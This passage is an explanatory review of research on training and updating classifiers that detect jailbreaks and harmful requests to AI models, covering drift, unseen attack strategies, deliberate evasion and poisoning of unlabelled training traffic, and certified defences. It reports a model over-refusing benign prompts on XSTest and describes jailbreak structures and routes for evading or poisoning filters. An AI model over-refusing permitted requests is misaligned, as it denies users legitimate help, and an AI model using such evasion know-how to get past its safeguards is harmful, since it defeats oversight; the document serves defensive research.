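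The order helps only if the examples change gradually. When the researchers replaced the slowly rotating digits with a mixture of upright and fully rotated ones, and raised the rotated share by 5 percentage points at a time, accuracy was 33.5%, against 33.0% for a direct jump. None of the digits was partly rotated, so the first classifier mislabelled the rotated ones from the start. A new attack that people copy from a forum may spread through traffic in the same way, with its share growing gradually but each copy as unfamiliar to the classifier as the first.

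### Early results on real shifts

Tests on less orderly data were discouraging. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of using unlabelled data on eight datasets with realistic shifts. The dataset closest to harmful requests contains 448,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not and 1.55 million unlabelled ones. The shift is between comments that mention different demographic groups, not between dates, and classifiers are judged by their accuracy on the group where they do worst.

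Supervised training reached 66.6% and pseudo-labels 66.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Further pre-training of the language model on the unlabelled comments gave 65.7%. True labels for all the comments raised the figure only to 69.4%, so pseudo-labels had little room to improve it.

One satellite image dataset has training images from before 2013 and test images from later years. Supervised training reached 34.8% accuracy in the worst region. FixMatch, which updates its pseudo-labels throughout training, reached 32.1%, while Noisy Student, which finishes training one classifier before using it to label data for the next, reached 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly changing pseudo-labels may hurt accuracy. Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels gave 58.7%, so Noisy Student closed only a small part of the gap.

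Later results on harmful prompts are also mixed. Dinută and colleagues' semi-supervised classifiers improved on data like their training set, but when tested on OpenAI's moderation set, all those trained with 2,000 labels did worse than a supervised classifier. Another result, where the attacks changed more slowly, was much better.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests self-training on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak combines a payload, the harmful question itself, with an exploit, usually a reusable template that tells the model to ignore its rules. The data came from public sources because privacy restrictions ruled out using a provider's own traffic.

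About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to simulate what people might have sent, drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws were weighted towards templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and the rest towards templates whose votes were rising quickly, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled that material because many of the original labels were unsuitable. The benign requests came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with a chatbot.

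The detector, a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, learned from labelled requests for the first month. Each week after that, it labelled the new requests and retrained on everything collected so far. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining on its own labels. Weekly retraining on true labels also achieved 99.7%.

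The gain depended on the set-up. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is looser than the rate in the main result. Each row refers to the 3-billion-parameter detector with all weights fine-tuned, unless it names another model.

| First labelled period and later training | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
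| One week, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week, retrained every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not reported |
| One month, only the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | 96.8% | not reported |
| One month, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
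| One month, language model frozen, only a final classifier trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of labels, self-training did slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3%, but retraining every two months did not help. The self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a month of labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data. A better first classifier passes fewer mistakes on to later ones, so retraining can be less frequent.

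Training only on uncertain requests saves computing time, and Piet and colleagues expected such requests to be the most informative about drift. But uncertain requests are also the most likely to have wrong pseudo-labels. FixMatch instead keeps only confident predictions.

The frozen model had the highest recall of any version when given true labels. Its vectors evidently contained enough information to separate the later jailbreaks, so the shortfall came from the pseudo-labels. A provider that runs a linear probe on a fixed model's vectors is in a similar position and shouldn't assume that self-training will keep the probe up to date.

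Only the main comparison was run more than once. The unretrained detector's recall varied by about 2 points between runs, so the small losses in the table could be due to chance. The gap of 2 to 5 points between self-training and true labels in the weaker set-ups is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears in several of them.

### How far the result reaches

An average month of this dataset contains about 2,400 requests, including 390 jailbreaks. If only 0.5% of requests were jailbreaks, a team would have to read about 78,000 requests to find that many. The one-week version had about 90 jailbreaks and was too small for self-training to work well. A provider with a few dozen confirmed cases therefore has fewer than the method had when it succeeded.

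Jailbreaks make up about one in six requests in the dataset, and this high share also keeps the pseudo-labels accurate. If a detector with 99.8% recall and a 1% false positive rate assigned the pseudo-labels, about 95% of the harmful ones would be correct. If jailbreaks made up 0.5% of requests, only a third of the harmful pseudo-labels would be correct.

Most of the attacks are also repeats. The 76 templates account for more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and each appears about 40 times on average with different payloads. Once the detector catches some copies of a new template, retraining can help it catch the rest. New templates enter the mixture at full strength, much as in the digit experiment where self-training failed. Self-training probably worked here because many new templates resembled old ones closely enough for the existing detector to catch them. Piet and colleagues likewise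 attribute the success to slow drift.

The harmful and benign requests come from different sources, so the detector may have learned partly to tell the sources apart, which can make test scores misleading. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's vectors using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. AUROC was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 91.2% when he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. Datasets that mixed the two classes also showed large gaps between the two tests.

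Fomin did not test Piet and colleagues' data, but nearly all the jailbreaks in it come from websites and forums, and all the benign requests come from a chatbot log. This difference in source lasts for the whole ten months, so a detector that relied on it would keep producing good pseudo-labels as the templates changed. The detector would lose this advantage on a provider's logs, where all requests have the same source.

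Piet and colleagues also define the task more narrowly than most policies do. They count a harmful question without a jailbreak as benign, so the detector learns to recognise attempts to get around a model's rules, which are only some of the requests a provider forbids. They assume that the correct label for a request never changes and that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it. Their result is good evidence that a well-trained detector can keep up as new public jailbreak templates slowly appear, but a provider's traffic may change in other ways.

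### Attacks of an unseen kind

How well a detector handles a new attack depends on how much the attack differs from those in its training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, sorted jailbreaks by strategy, such as asking the model to play a character or to pretend to be a superior model without restrictions. They trained a small language model on all but one strategy and tested it on the one left out. It missed between 0% and 8% of the unseen jailbreaks, compared with 1.7% when the test strategies also appeared in training.

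The detector missed none of the jailbreaks in two of the groups, but closely related strategies had remained in the training data. The 8% figure was for ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules and had the least in common with the rest. Hawkins and colleagues tested only the five most common strategies. A classifier had assigned most of the strategy labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some jailbreaks of the supposedly unseen kind may have been in the training set.

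Piet and colleagues tested the self-training detector on much less familiar attacks, made with GCG and AutoDAN, which automatically search for text that makes a model comply. GCG's results often look like gibberish. Among prompts that produced a harmful response, the detector caught 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. It would have given the rest the pseudo-label "benign" and trained on them.

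### Judging a request by its effect

For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that needs no training. It checks whether a suspected exploit makes a model misbehave, in these steps:

1. Check the model's response to the request with OpenAI's moderation service, and continue only if the response is harmful.
2. Ask a language model to separate the exploit from the payload.
3. Insert ten known harmful questions into the exploit, one at a time, and send each to a small language model.
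4. Count how many different categories of harm appear in the ten responses, and flag the request if there are at least five.

Counting the categories of harmful output that a prompt produces distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt with only one use. A long story designed to elicit violent fiction may produce violent fiction all ten times because the model does not answer the inserted question, and this counts as one category. A jailbreak that works with any inserted question produces instructions for fraud, self-harm, hacking and so on, which count as separate categories.

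On the main dataset, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had worked, at a false positive rate of 1%. It also caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had produced harmful responses. Most of its misses on these automated attacks came from step 2, where the language model had trouble separating nonsensical text from the payload. The signal holds up better on new attacks because attackers can freely change an exploit's wording but still need it to produce harmful responses.

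The method needs up to ten extra responses for each suspicious request, and it cannot block an attack before the model has replied. It also misses exploits that work on the provider's model but not on the small one. Its 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic action on rare harms, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it mainly to flag possible new threats for analysts, who can then add examples to the first detector's training data.

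*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates a similar loop. When its input check misses a jailbreak but its output check catches the response, it stores the prompt as a candidate for the next update. Because the candidate's label is based on the response, which wasn't available to the input check, it is less likely than an ordinary pseudo-label to repeat that check's mistake.

### Updating when something new arrives

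Another approach is to change the detector during use. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models. A large language model first turns the provider's policy into a list of unsafe concepts, such as "phishing attempts", which the detector stores as vectors in a memory. The detector then calculates how strongly each input's text and image match every concept. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, learns from safe inputs what these matches normally look like. The detector flags an input as harmful if the reconstruction error is large.

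To update the memory, JailDAM finds the stored concepts most similar to the new input S and replaces the least-used concept with

R = S − Σ wᵢPᵢ

where the Pᵢ are the similar concepts and the weights wᵢ increase with similarity. R is the part of the input that existing concepts do not explain. On three sets of attacks, updating raised AUROC from 90.4% to 94.7%, from 83.8% to 94.5%, and from 85.3% to 87.3%. The paper's main results list 94.7% for the third set, so the size of that gain is unclear.

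No label confirms that a new memory is unsafe. Nian and colleagues also contradict themselves about when the memory is updated. In their overview, an update happens when an input matches the memory poorly, but their formula requires the strongest match to exceed a threshold. Under the first rule, an unusual benign request could be stored as an "unsafe concept". Their tests could easily miss this problem, because all the benign inputs came from a single dataset.

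*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains only when a request lies far from the training data, using a distance that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Ming and colleagues object that harmful content in ordinary-looking language may never trigger such an update. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead monitors the whole stream of attacks and raises an alarm when the stream has changed enough to justify recalibration. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on independent data each day, has about a 79% chance of raising at least one in a 30-day month.

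Ming and colleagues describe a system in production at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, that leaves the decision to people. It measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and keeps the conversation if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training examples themselves. It then clusters the conversations it kept and sends any cluster of at least 30 to the security team. A new harm that makes up 0.01% of traffic would take about 300,000 conversations to reach that size, even if the system flagged every instance. The team also collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, forums and its own tests.

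Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half benign. The company reports that an update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The company handled 14 of 15 new threats this way in two months.

For these updates, Ming and colleagues' system compares the deployed classifier's verdicts on new examples with the intended labels and adjusts the training set to counteract the classifier's errors. They found that on an unfamiliar threat the classifier tends to err in one direction, either missing most of the harmful requests or blocking most of the benign ones. Self-training on the classifier's own labels would copy that error, so the system doesn't rely on them.

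Even this system would miss most policy changes. If a provider forbids something that already appears as benign in the training data, the affected requests lie close to known examples and so do not look new. Such gaps tend to come to light when people report them. In one example, a bank reported that the filter was letting through requests that facilitated gambling.

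## Deliberate manipulation of requests and of training traffic

Some changes in traffic come from people who want the classifier to fail. They may send evasive requests, which are harmful requests written to get past an already trained classifier, or planted traffic, which is meant to corrupt a classifier that later trains on it. Natural drift does not depend on the classifier's decision boundary, but people trying to evade a filter will keep using whatever gets through.

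### Small edits that reverse the label

The smoothness assumption fails when nearly identical requests have opposite labels. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains such cases, with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The safe prompts come in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violent acts in video games.

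To score one prompt of such a pair at 0.05 and the other at 0.95, a classifier has to raise its score by 0.9 over the distance between their vectors. If that distance is a twentieth of the distance between a typical harmful request and a typical benign one, the score must rise 20 times as steeply as it would between those two. Label propagation and consistency training both discourage such steep changes. More unlabelled traffic will not reveal that the two prompts have different labels, so the provider needs labelled pairs from both sides of the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes earlier work that hardens classifiers with such pairs, in which a minimal edit changes the label. It also presents a multilingual request classifier whose developers concentrated some of their training data near the boundary.

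Röttger and colleagues originally tested whether language models refused the safe prompts. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6% when run with its original instructions. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent or illegal act in a safe context. The researchers blamed lexical overfitting, which is excessive sensitivity to particular words.

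Recent request classifiers do much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest, or 12 of the 250 safe prompts. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reports an even lower rate. Both classifiers were trained on WildGuardMix, so XSTest was not part of their training data.

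A classifier with a low false positive rate on benign prompts that sound alarming can still have a high rate on other benign prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes on a language model's internal vectors with the model's own refusals. With the threshold set on benign prompts that sound alarming, a linear probe flagged 59% of benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model refused 4% of them. When the probe read the vectors at another position, it flagged 75%. The paper concludes that these probes shift false alarms from alarming words to jailbreak-style wording instead of reducing them. A provider therefore has to measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of benign request its users send.

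### The same intent in distant places

Smoothness also doesn't help when requests with the same intent lie far apart. A disguised request should get the same label as a blunt one, but its vector may be in a region with no labelled examples, or among benign requests for fiction or translation.

Consistency training tries to make a classifier treat such requests alike. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies it to classifiers that score a model's responses. A language model writes paraphrases of each response, and another discards those that change the meaning. The differences between the classifier's scores on the remaining paraphrases show how much it depends on wording. Training then reduces those differences, which requires no labels. The method covers only the rewordings that the paraphrasing model produces, and someone trying to evade the classifier may use others.

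Low-density separation depends even more on people not choosing their requests with the boundary in mind. A boundary through a sparse region causes few errors because few requests arrive there. The region is sparse because people have had little reason to write such requests, but someone who discovers that the classifier fails there has a reason to write them. Suppose a classifier is wrong about every request in a region that receives one in 100,000 requests. That region causes 10 errors per million requests. If someone discovers it and sends 5,000 harmful requests there, the errors rise to about 5,010.

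Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make the general argument that however rare a classifier's errors are, an adversary who finds one can repeat it. They also cite a study of spammers who got explicit images past filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle. A wide margin protects against small changes to a request, but a person who writes a request from scratch can cross any margin.

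### Unlabelled data against small changes

Within a limited distance, unlabelled data can make a classifier harder to evade. Adversarial robustness in this sense means giving the correct answer for an example and for every altered copy within a distance ε of it. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a classifier can learn to keep its answer stable without knowing the correct label. They used self-training, but gave the final classifier the loss

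ℓ(f(x), y) + β max D(f(x), f(x′))

where y is the label or pseudo-label, β is a weight, and D measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities differ between x and x′. The maximum runs over all altered copies x′ within ε of x. FixMatch uses an altered copy produced at random, whereas this method searches for the copy that changes the prediction most.

Carmon and colleagues first analysed a model with two equally common, bell-shaped classes in d dimensions. Suppose n₀ labels are enough to train a classifier with an error rate of at most one third, and let s = ε²√(d/n₀). Once s exceeds a fixed constant, a simple supervised rule trained on 4s·n₀ labels is guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.1% under the worst changes of size up to ε. Self-training has the same guarantee with n₀ labels and 288s·n₀ unlabelled examples. If n₀ is 50 and s is 10, either 2,000 labels or 50 labels and 144,000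 unlabelled examples are enough.

The equal class sizes matter because, if harmful requests made up only 0.5% of traffic, a first classifier that misclassifies a third of each class would be correct about only about 1% of the requests it pseudo-labels as harmful.

In their main experiment, the researchers added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled photographs. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs and under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

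| Training | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with the robust loss | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Self-training, with the robust loss | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0% |

Unlabelled data improved robustness only when the training loss explicitly rewarded robustness. Ordinary self-training may improve a filter's test scores without making it any harder to evade.

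*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached a similar result with only 4,000 labelled photographs. Unlabelled data improved accuracy under attack by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled photographs. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020), unlabelled images from a different source can help too, though the benefit depends on how noisy they are. In Carmon and colleagues' theory, if only a tenth of the unlabelled examples are relevant, the method needs ten times as many relevant ones, and so 100 times as many in total.

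These results are all on images, where a small change in pixel values seldom alters what the picture shows. In text, a very small edit to a request can reverse its label, as XSTest's pairs show. A provider would therefore have to replace "within ε" with a set of rewordings known to preserve intent, and the classifier would be robust only to rewordings of that kind.

### Declining to answer

A different guarantee covers requests of any kind, however far they are from the training data, if the classifier may abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a provider with n labelled requests from ordinary traffic and a batch of n unlabelled requests, some or all of which an adversary may have written. Their algorithm is transductive, because it uses the batch itself to decide where to abstain:

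1. Train a classifier h on the labelled requests.
2. Search for another rule c, from the same family as h, that agrees with h on every labelled request but disagrees with it on many requests in the batch.
3. Abstain wherever h and c disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining requests until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

To prove this, suppose the true rule belongs to the family and h fits the labelled requests perfectly, so the two agree on all of them. If h were still wrong about more than ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a labelled request, so it seldom abstains on new requests from ordinary traffic.

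Deciding whether to abstain on each request separately would not be enough, because an adversary can repeat one undetected error hundreds of times. Each of those requests may look normal by itself, and the repetition is visible only in the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by repeating the images that a classifier got wrong. A simple version of their method abstained mostly on the repeated images and stayed accurate on the rest.

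With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong and the share of ordinary requests on which it abstains are at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the family of rules, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules on vectors with nine coordinates, d is 10. With 1,000 labelled requests, the limit is about 47%. With a million it is 2%, which is four times the error rate of a filter that flags nothing when 0.5% of requests are harmful. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 600 million labels. A sharper proof would not remove the need for many labels, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the number of labels must grow in proportion to d/ε² in the worst case.

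The theorem has other conditions that a provider may not meet. Each request's correct label must stay the same, so a policy change invalidates the guarantee. Some rule in the family must also fit the data perfectly. If the best rule is wrong about a share η of requests, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, leaves open how best to handle this case. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) avoids abstention, but assumes that adversaries can alter requests only in ways that the provider knows in advance.

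The original algorithm also has to find the best rule in the family, which can take too long to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete and efficient algorithms for basic families such as linear rules, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds another. Fast algorithms usually need assumptions about the training data, but *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) removes them for linear rules if the learner may ask for the labels of requests it chooses. However, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a classifier that must always answer can have no guarantee without assumptions about how traffic changes.

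When its classifier abstains, a live service can refuse the request, pass it to a slower model or hold it for a person. If staff review every abstention, a classifier that abstains on 0.1% of a million ordinary requests a day gives them 1,000 extra cases to read, and one that abstains on 2% gives them 20,000. The theorem places no fixed limit on abstentions in the manipulated part of the traffic, so an adversary can also fill the review queue by sending large numbers of strange requests.

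A live service also cannot wait for a complete batch before replying. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm once a day on requests the service has already answered and sending the abstentions to inspectors. That would not stop the first harmful replies, but it could reveal a new kind of evasion within a day. They also warn against using the method when the training data leave out some groups of people, because the abstentions would fall mostly on those groups. For example, a provider with few labelled requests in Swahili would delay or refuse requests from its Swahili-speaking users.

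### Why unlabelled traffic gives outsiders influence

Staff choose and label the examples in a labelled set, whereas outsiders choose the examples in unlabelled traffic and the training method labels them. An outsider who can guess which label the method will assign to a request can therefore add examples with that label to the training data, without access to the provider's staff or systems.

Planted requests affect each training method differently. Transductive support vector machines place their decision boundary in sparse regions, which planted requests can fill. Label propagation relies on links between requests, and each planted request adds links. Positive-unlabelled learning estimates its false alarms from the mixture of requests in unlabelled traffic, which planted requests change. Even a small share of planted traffic can matter because harmful requests are rare. If 0.5% of a million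 requests are harmful, 1,000 planted requests make up 0.1% of the traffic but equal a fifth of the number of harmful requests.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found in experiments on images that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data could make a classifier mislabel a chosen image. Having people check every unlabelled example would prevent this, but checking the examples would take about as much work as labelling them.

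Carlini proposed a check that needs less computation, based on how pseudo-labels change during training. Many other examples influence the prediction for an ordinary example, whereas the planted examples in his tests mainly influenced one another. The provider records every prediction after each round of training and looks for small groups of examples in which changes in one prediction repeatedly follow changes in another. It then removes those groups and trains again, which doubles the training time. In every test where the manipulation had worked, the check separated planted images from ordinary ones perfectly. Where the manipulation had failed, the check also removed about 0.1% of the ordinary images.

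The ordinary images that came closest to being removed were near-duplicates of one another. This could be a serious weakness when the check is applied to requests, because many people copy the same template for a cover letter or a jailbreak. Carlini also expected future attacks to defeat the check.

Later defences deal with backdoors, where a classifier behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, reduced the average success rate of such attacks on semi-supervised image classifiers from 84.7% to 1.8%. Their method blurs each image to weaken the pattern, mixes unlabelled images with labelled ones from other classes, and early in training teaches the classifier which classes an image does not belong to. Blurring has no direct counterpart for text. Teaching the classifier which classes to rule out also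 serves no purpose when there are only two, because "not benign" means the same as "harmful". The researchers describe their work as one of few defences against this threat. An earlier one, *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024), also concerns images.

### Counting how many planted items a vote can tolerate

Defences that only pass tests may fail against the next attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction will stay the same whatever the planted items contain, as long as there are few enough of them. The best-known method for training data is that of Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and it has three steps:

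1. Assign each training item to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the item itself, so that adding an item never moves another one.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give each new request the label that most of the models choose.

Each planted item enters one group and can change the vote of one model. Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11 that a request is harmful. If planted items change 14 votes, the request is still flagged, 26 to 25. A fifteenth change would reverse the result to 25 to 26. In general, with an odd number of models and two labels, up to (a − b)/2 votes, rounded down, can change without reversing a result of a to b.

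*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises the theorem to data whose items depend on one another, such as the nodes and links of a graph. If one item can affect up to two models, the vote in the example tolerates only seven planted items. The certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so if 40 of the 51 models were wrong before anyone planted anything, it guarantees that the label stays wrong.

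Certification lowers accuracy when labels are few, because splitting the labels into groups leaves each model with hardly any. Gosch and colleagues used Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven classes. With 281 groups, each model had about four labels, fewer than one per class. Even with 80 groups, the models' vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the data.

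Pseudo-labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. Within each group, the researchers spread the few labels by label propagation, then trained a network and added its most confident predictions as labels. Accuracy typically returned to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy also improved. Propagation worked best as the first step, because a network learns little from about ten labels. Like other label propagation, the method has trouble where linked items often belong to different classes.

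Splitting the labels among models works much worse when one class is rare. If 1,000 random labels include only five harmful examples, at least 46 of 51 models train on no harmful requests, so the vote would almost never flag one.

A provider can defend against planted traffic without splitting its labels. In Gosch and colleagues' general theorem, every model may use all the data that the provider trusts, and only the data that outsiders could have altered must be divided. A provider that trusts its labels could therefore give the full labelled set to each of 51 models and divide only the unlabelled traffic among them. Levine and Feizi assume the opposite in their semi-supervised version, which shares all the unlabelled images and splits the labels. It protects half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 altered labels but offers no protection against planted images. Their general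 version covers planted images, but tolerated only nine. Gosch and colleagues certify against altered labels and links, not planted nodes, so neither paper tested sharing trusted labels while dividing unlabelled data that may contain planted examples, which is the arrangement that would suit a provider.

That arrangement has drawbacks too. The provider has to pseudo-label each group separately, and the models cannot share an encoder fine-tuned on all the traffic, because one planted request could otherwise affect every model. If a new fraud accounts for 100 requests in the logs, each model would train on only about two of them. The vote also tolerates only a small number of planted requests. To tolerate 1,000, or 0.1% of a million requests, a provider would need at least 2,001 models, all of which agree.

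There may be no method much better than splitting and voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this approach comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the individual models learn as much as possible from little data. The argument rests on a conjecture that nobody has proved in general.

Voting can protect against more altered data than its certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested ensembles of 20 language models after manipulating 10% of the data recording people's preferences between answers. Under one sampling setting, attacks succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the topic, against a small model trained on all the data, and less than 2% of the time against the ensemble. A certificate for a majority vote of 20 models could cover at most ten altered items. However,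 the experiment used one existing attack, and someone who knew about the vote might design a better one.

### Safeguards for a provider's logs

Removing duplicates is the easiest protection, and it prevents one request from gaining influence through repetition. It doesn't catch reworded copies unless the provider also groups requests with similar vectors, which may discard honest requests on common subjects. It also distorts the class proportions. If 400 people send the same harmful template, only one of those requests remains. The provider should therefore estimate prevalence and set thresholds on the original traffic, and use the deduplicated set only for training.

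Limiting each account's weight in training also deals with reworded copies. If training uses at most 20 requests per account, an outsider who wants to contribute 1,000 needs 50 accounts. That is difficult if opening an account requires a payment card or a contract, but the limit is almost no obstacle if accounts are free. It also reduces the influence of large honest customers, such as a security firm that sends the unusual but permitted requests the classifier most needs to learn from. Approved customers could have a higher limit.

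Account records can also improve a certified vote. If the provider assigns whole accounts to groups, one account can affect only one model, however many requests it sends. The 40-to-11 vote would then tolerate 14 malicious accounts instead of 14 planted requests.

Delaying traffic before it enters training gives investigators time to find malicious accounts and delete what they sent, but the classifier then learns about new attacks later. In the ten-month experiment with jailbreaks, a detector that started with a month of labels did as well when retrained monthly as when retrained weekly, so a delay of a few weeks may do little harm when attacks change slowly. A provider can still train on labelled examples of urgent threats immediately and delay only the unlabelled traffic. No published study appears to have measured how well account limits or delays protect a harmful-request classifier.

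A trusted labelled set is the most useful safeguard, because a provider can test every new classifier on it before release. Staff should check its labels and keep it out of training. Such a test can reveal a general loss of recall, but it may miss an attack on one narrow subject. If one kind of fraud makes up 0.5% of harmful requests, a random set of 300 harmful examples has a 22% chance of including no examples of it.

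Comparing the new classifier with the previous one can cover some of that gap. The provider runs both on the same recent traffic, and staff read the requests that the old one flags and the new one lets through. If the old classifier flags 5,000 requests and the new one lets 2% of them through, staff have 100 to read. If those 100 include a cluster of harmful requests, the provider has reason to keep the old classifier in service and find out which accounts supplied the training examples near that cluster.

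## How to spend a small label budget

A provider that can pay for 1,000 labels can choose which requests people label, generate variants of the harmful ones they find, or have a large language model write most of the labels. These are alternatives to labelling random requests and leaving the rest to semi-supervised training. The provider also has to keep some labels for testing, which can require more labels than training when harmful requests are rare.

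### Choosing which requests people label

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which requests people label next. Uncertainty sampling picks the requests with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. If four requests score 0.02, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.97, and staff have time to label two, they would label those at 0.45 and 0.52. But these may be two versions of the same question about a Python command, so the second label would add little. Diversity sampling avoids such repetition by clustering the requests and taking a few from each cluster.

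Both methods can miss harmful requests. Uncertainty sampling doesn't select a fraud request that scores 0.03, so confident mistakes go uncorrected, as they do in self-training. Diversity sampling finds the fraud only if the encoder puts it in its own cluster. The selected requests are also not a representative sample of the traffic, so the provider cannot use the harmful share among them as an estimate of π.

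*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system on production data. OpenAI drew a large random sample, scored it with the latest classifier, and chose examples to label at random, from those with high scores, and from those with scores near 0.5. The high-scoring group supplied likely harmful examples, and the random group kept part of the labelled set representative. OpenAI left out diversity sampling because of the computation it required.

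The test of this approach started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, 500,000 production samples were scored and about 2,000 of them were labelled. About 40% of the actively selected samples broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. A batch of 2,000 therefore contained about 800 violations, and finding that many at random would take about 23,500 labels. Hateful threats, the rarest category, made up 0.67% of the actively selected samples, compared with 0.03% of random ones, which is about 13 examples per batch instead of fewer than one. Active selection also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

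The method's main assumption is that the first classifier already gives some harmful requests a raised score. Each label costs as much as before, and the provider also has to score the pool. The experiment also used about 5,500 labelled production samples for validation, almost as many as it selected for training.

### What unlabelled production data added

Markov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled production data helped at different stages of the project. They had labelled public text, but it differed from production traffic, which was often much longer. Their method trains a second network, the critic, to tell the two sources apart from the classifier's internal vectors. The classifier learns to label the public text correctly while making the critic's task as hard as possible, so that it relies on features common to both sources. The training objective is

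classification loss + 0.01 × |average critic output on public text − average critic output on production text|

where the critic tries to make the second term large and the classifier tries to make it small. Only the first term needs labels.

The table gives AUPRC on production data as a percentage. The public set had about 90,000 labelled examples. The larger set added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production samples. The method used 100,000 unlabelled production samples in both cases.

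| Category | Public labels | Public labels and unlabelled data | Larger labelled set | Larger labelled set and unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 6.3 | 28.1 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| Harassment | 25.8 | 36.9 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Violence | 49.0 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
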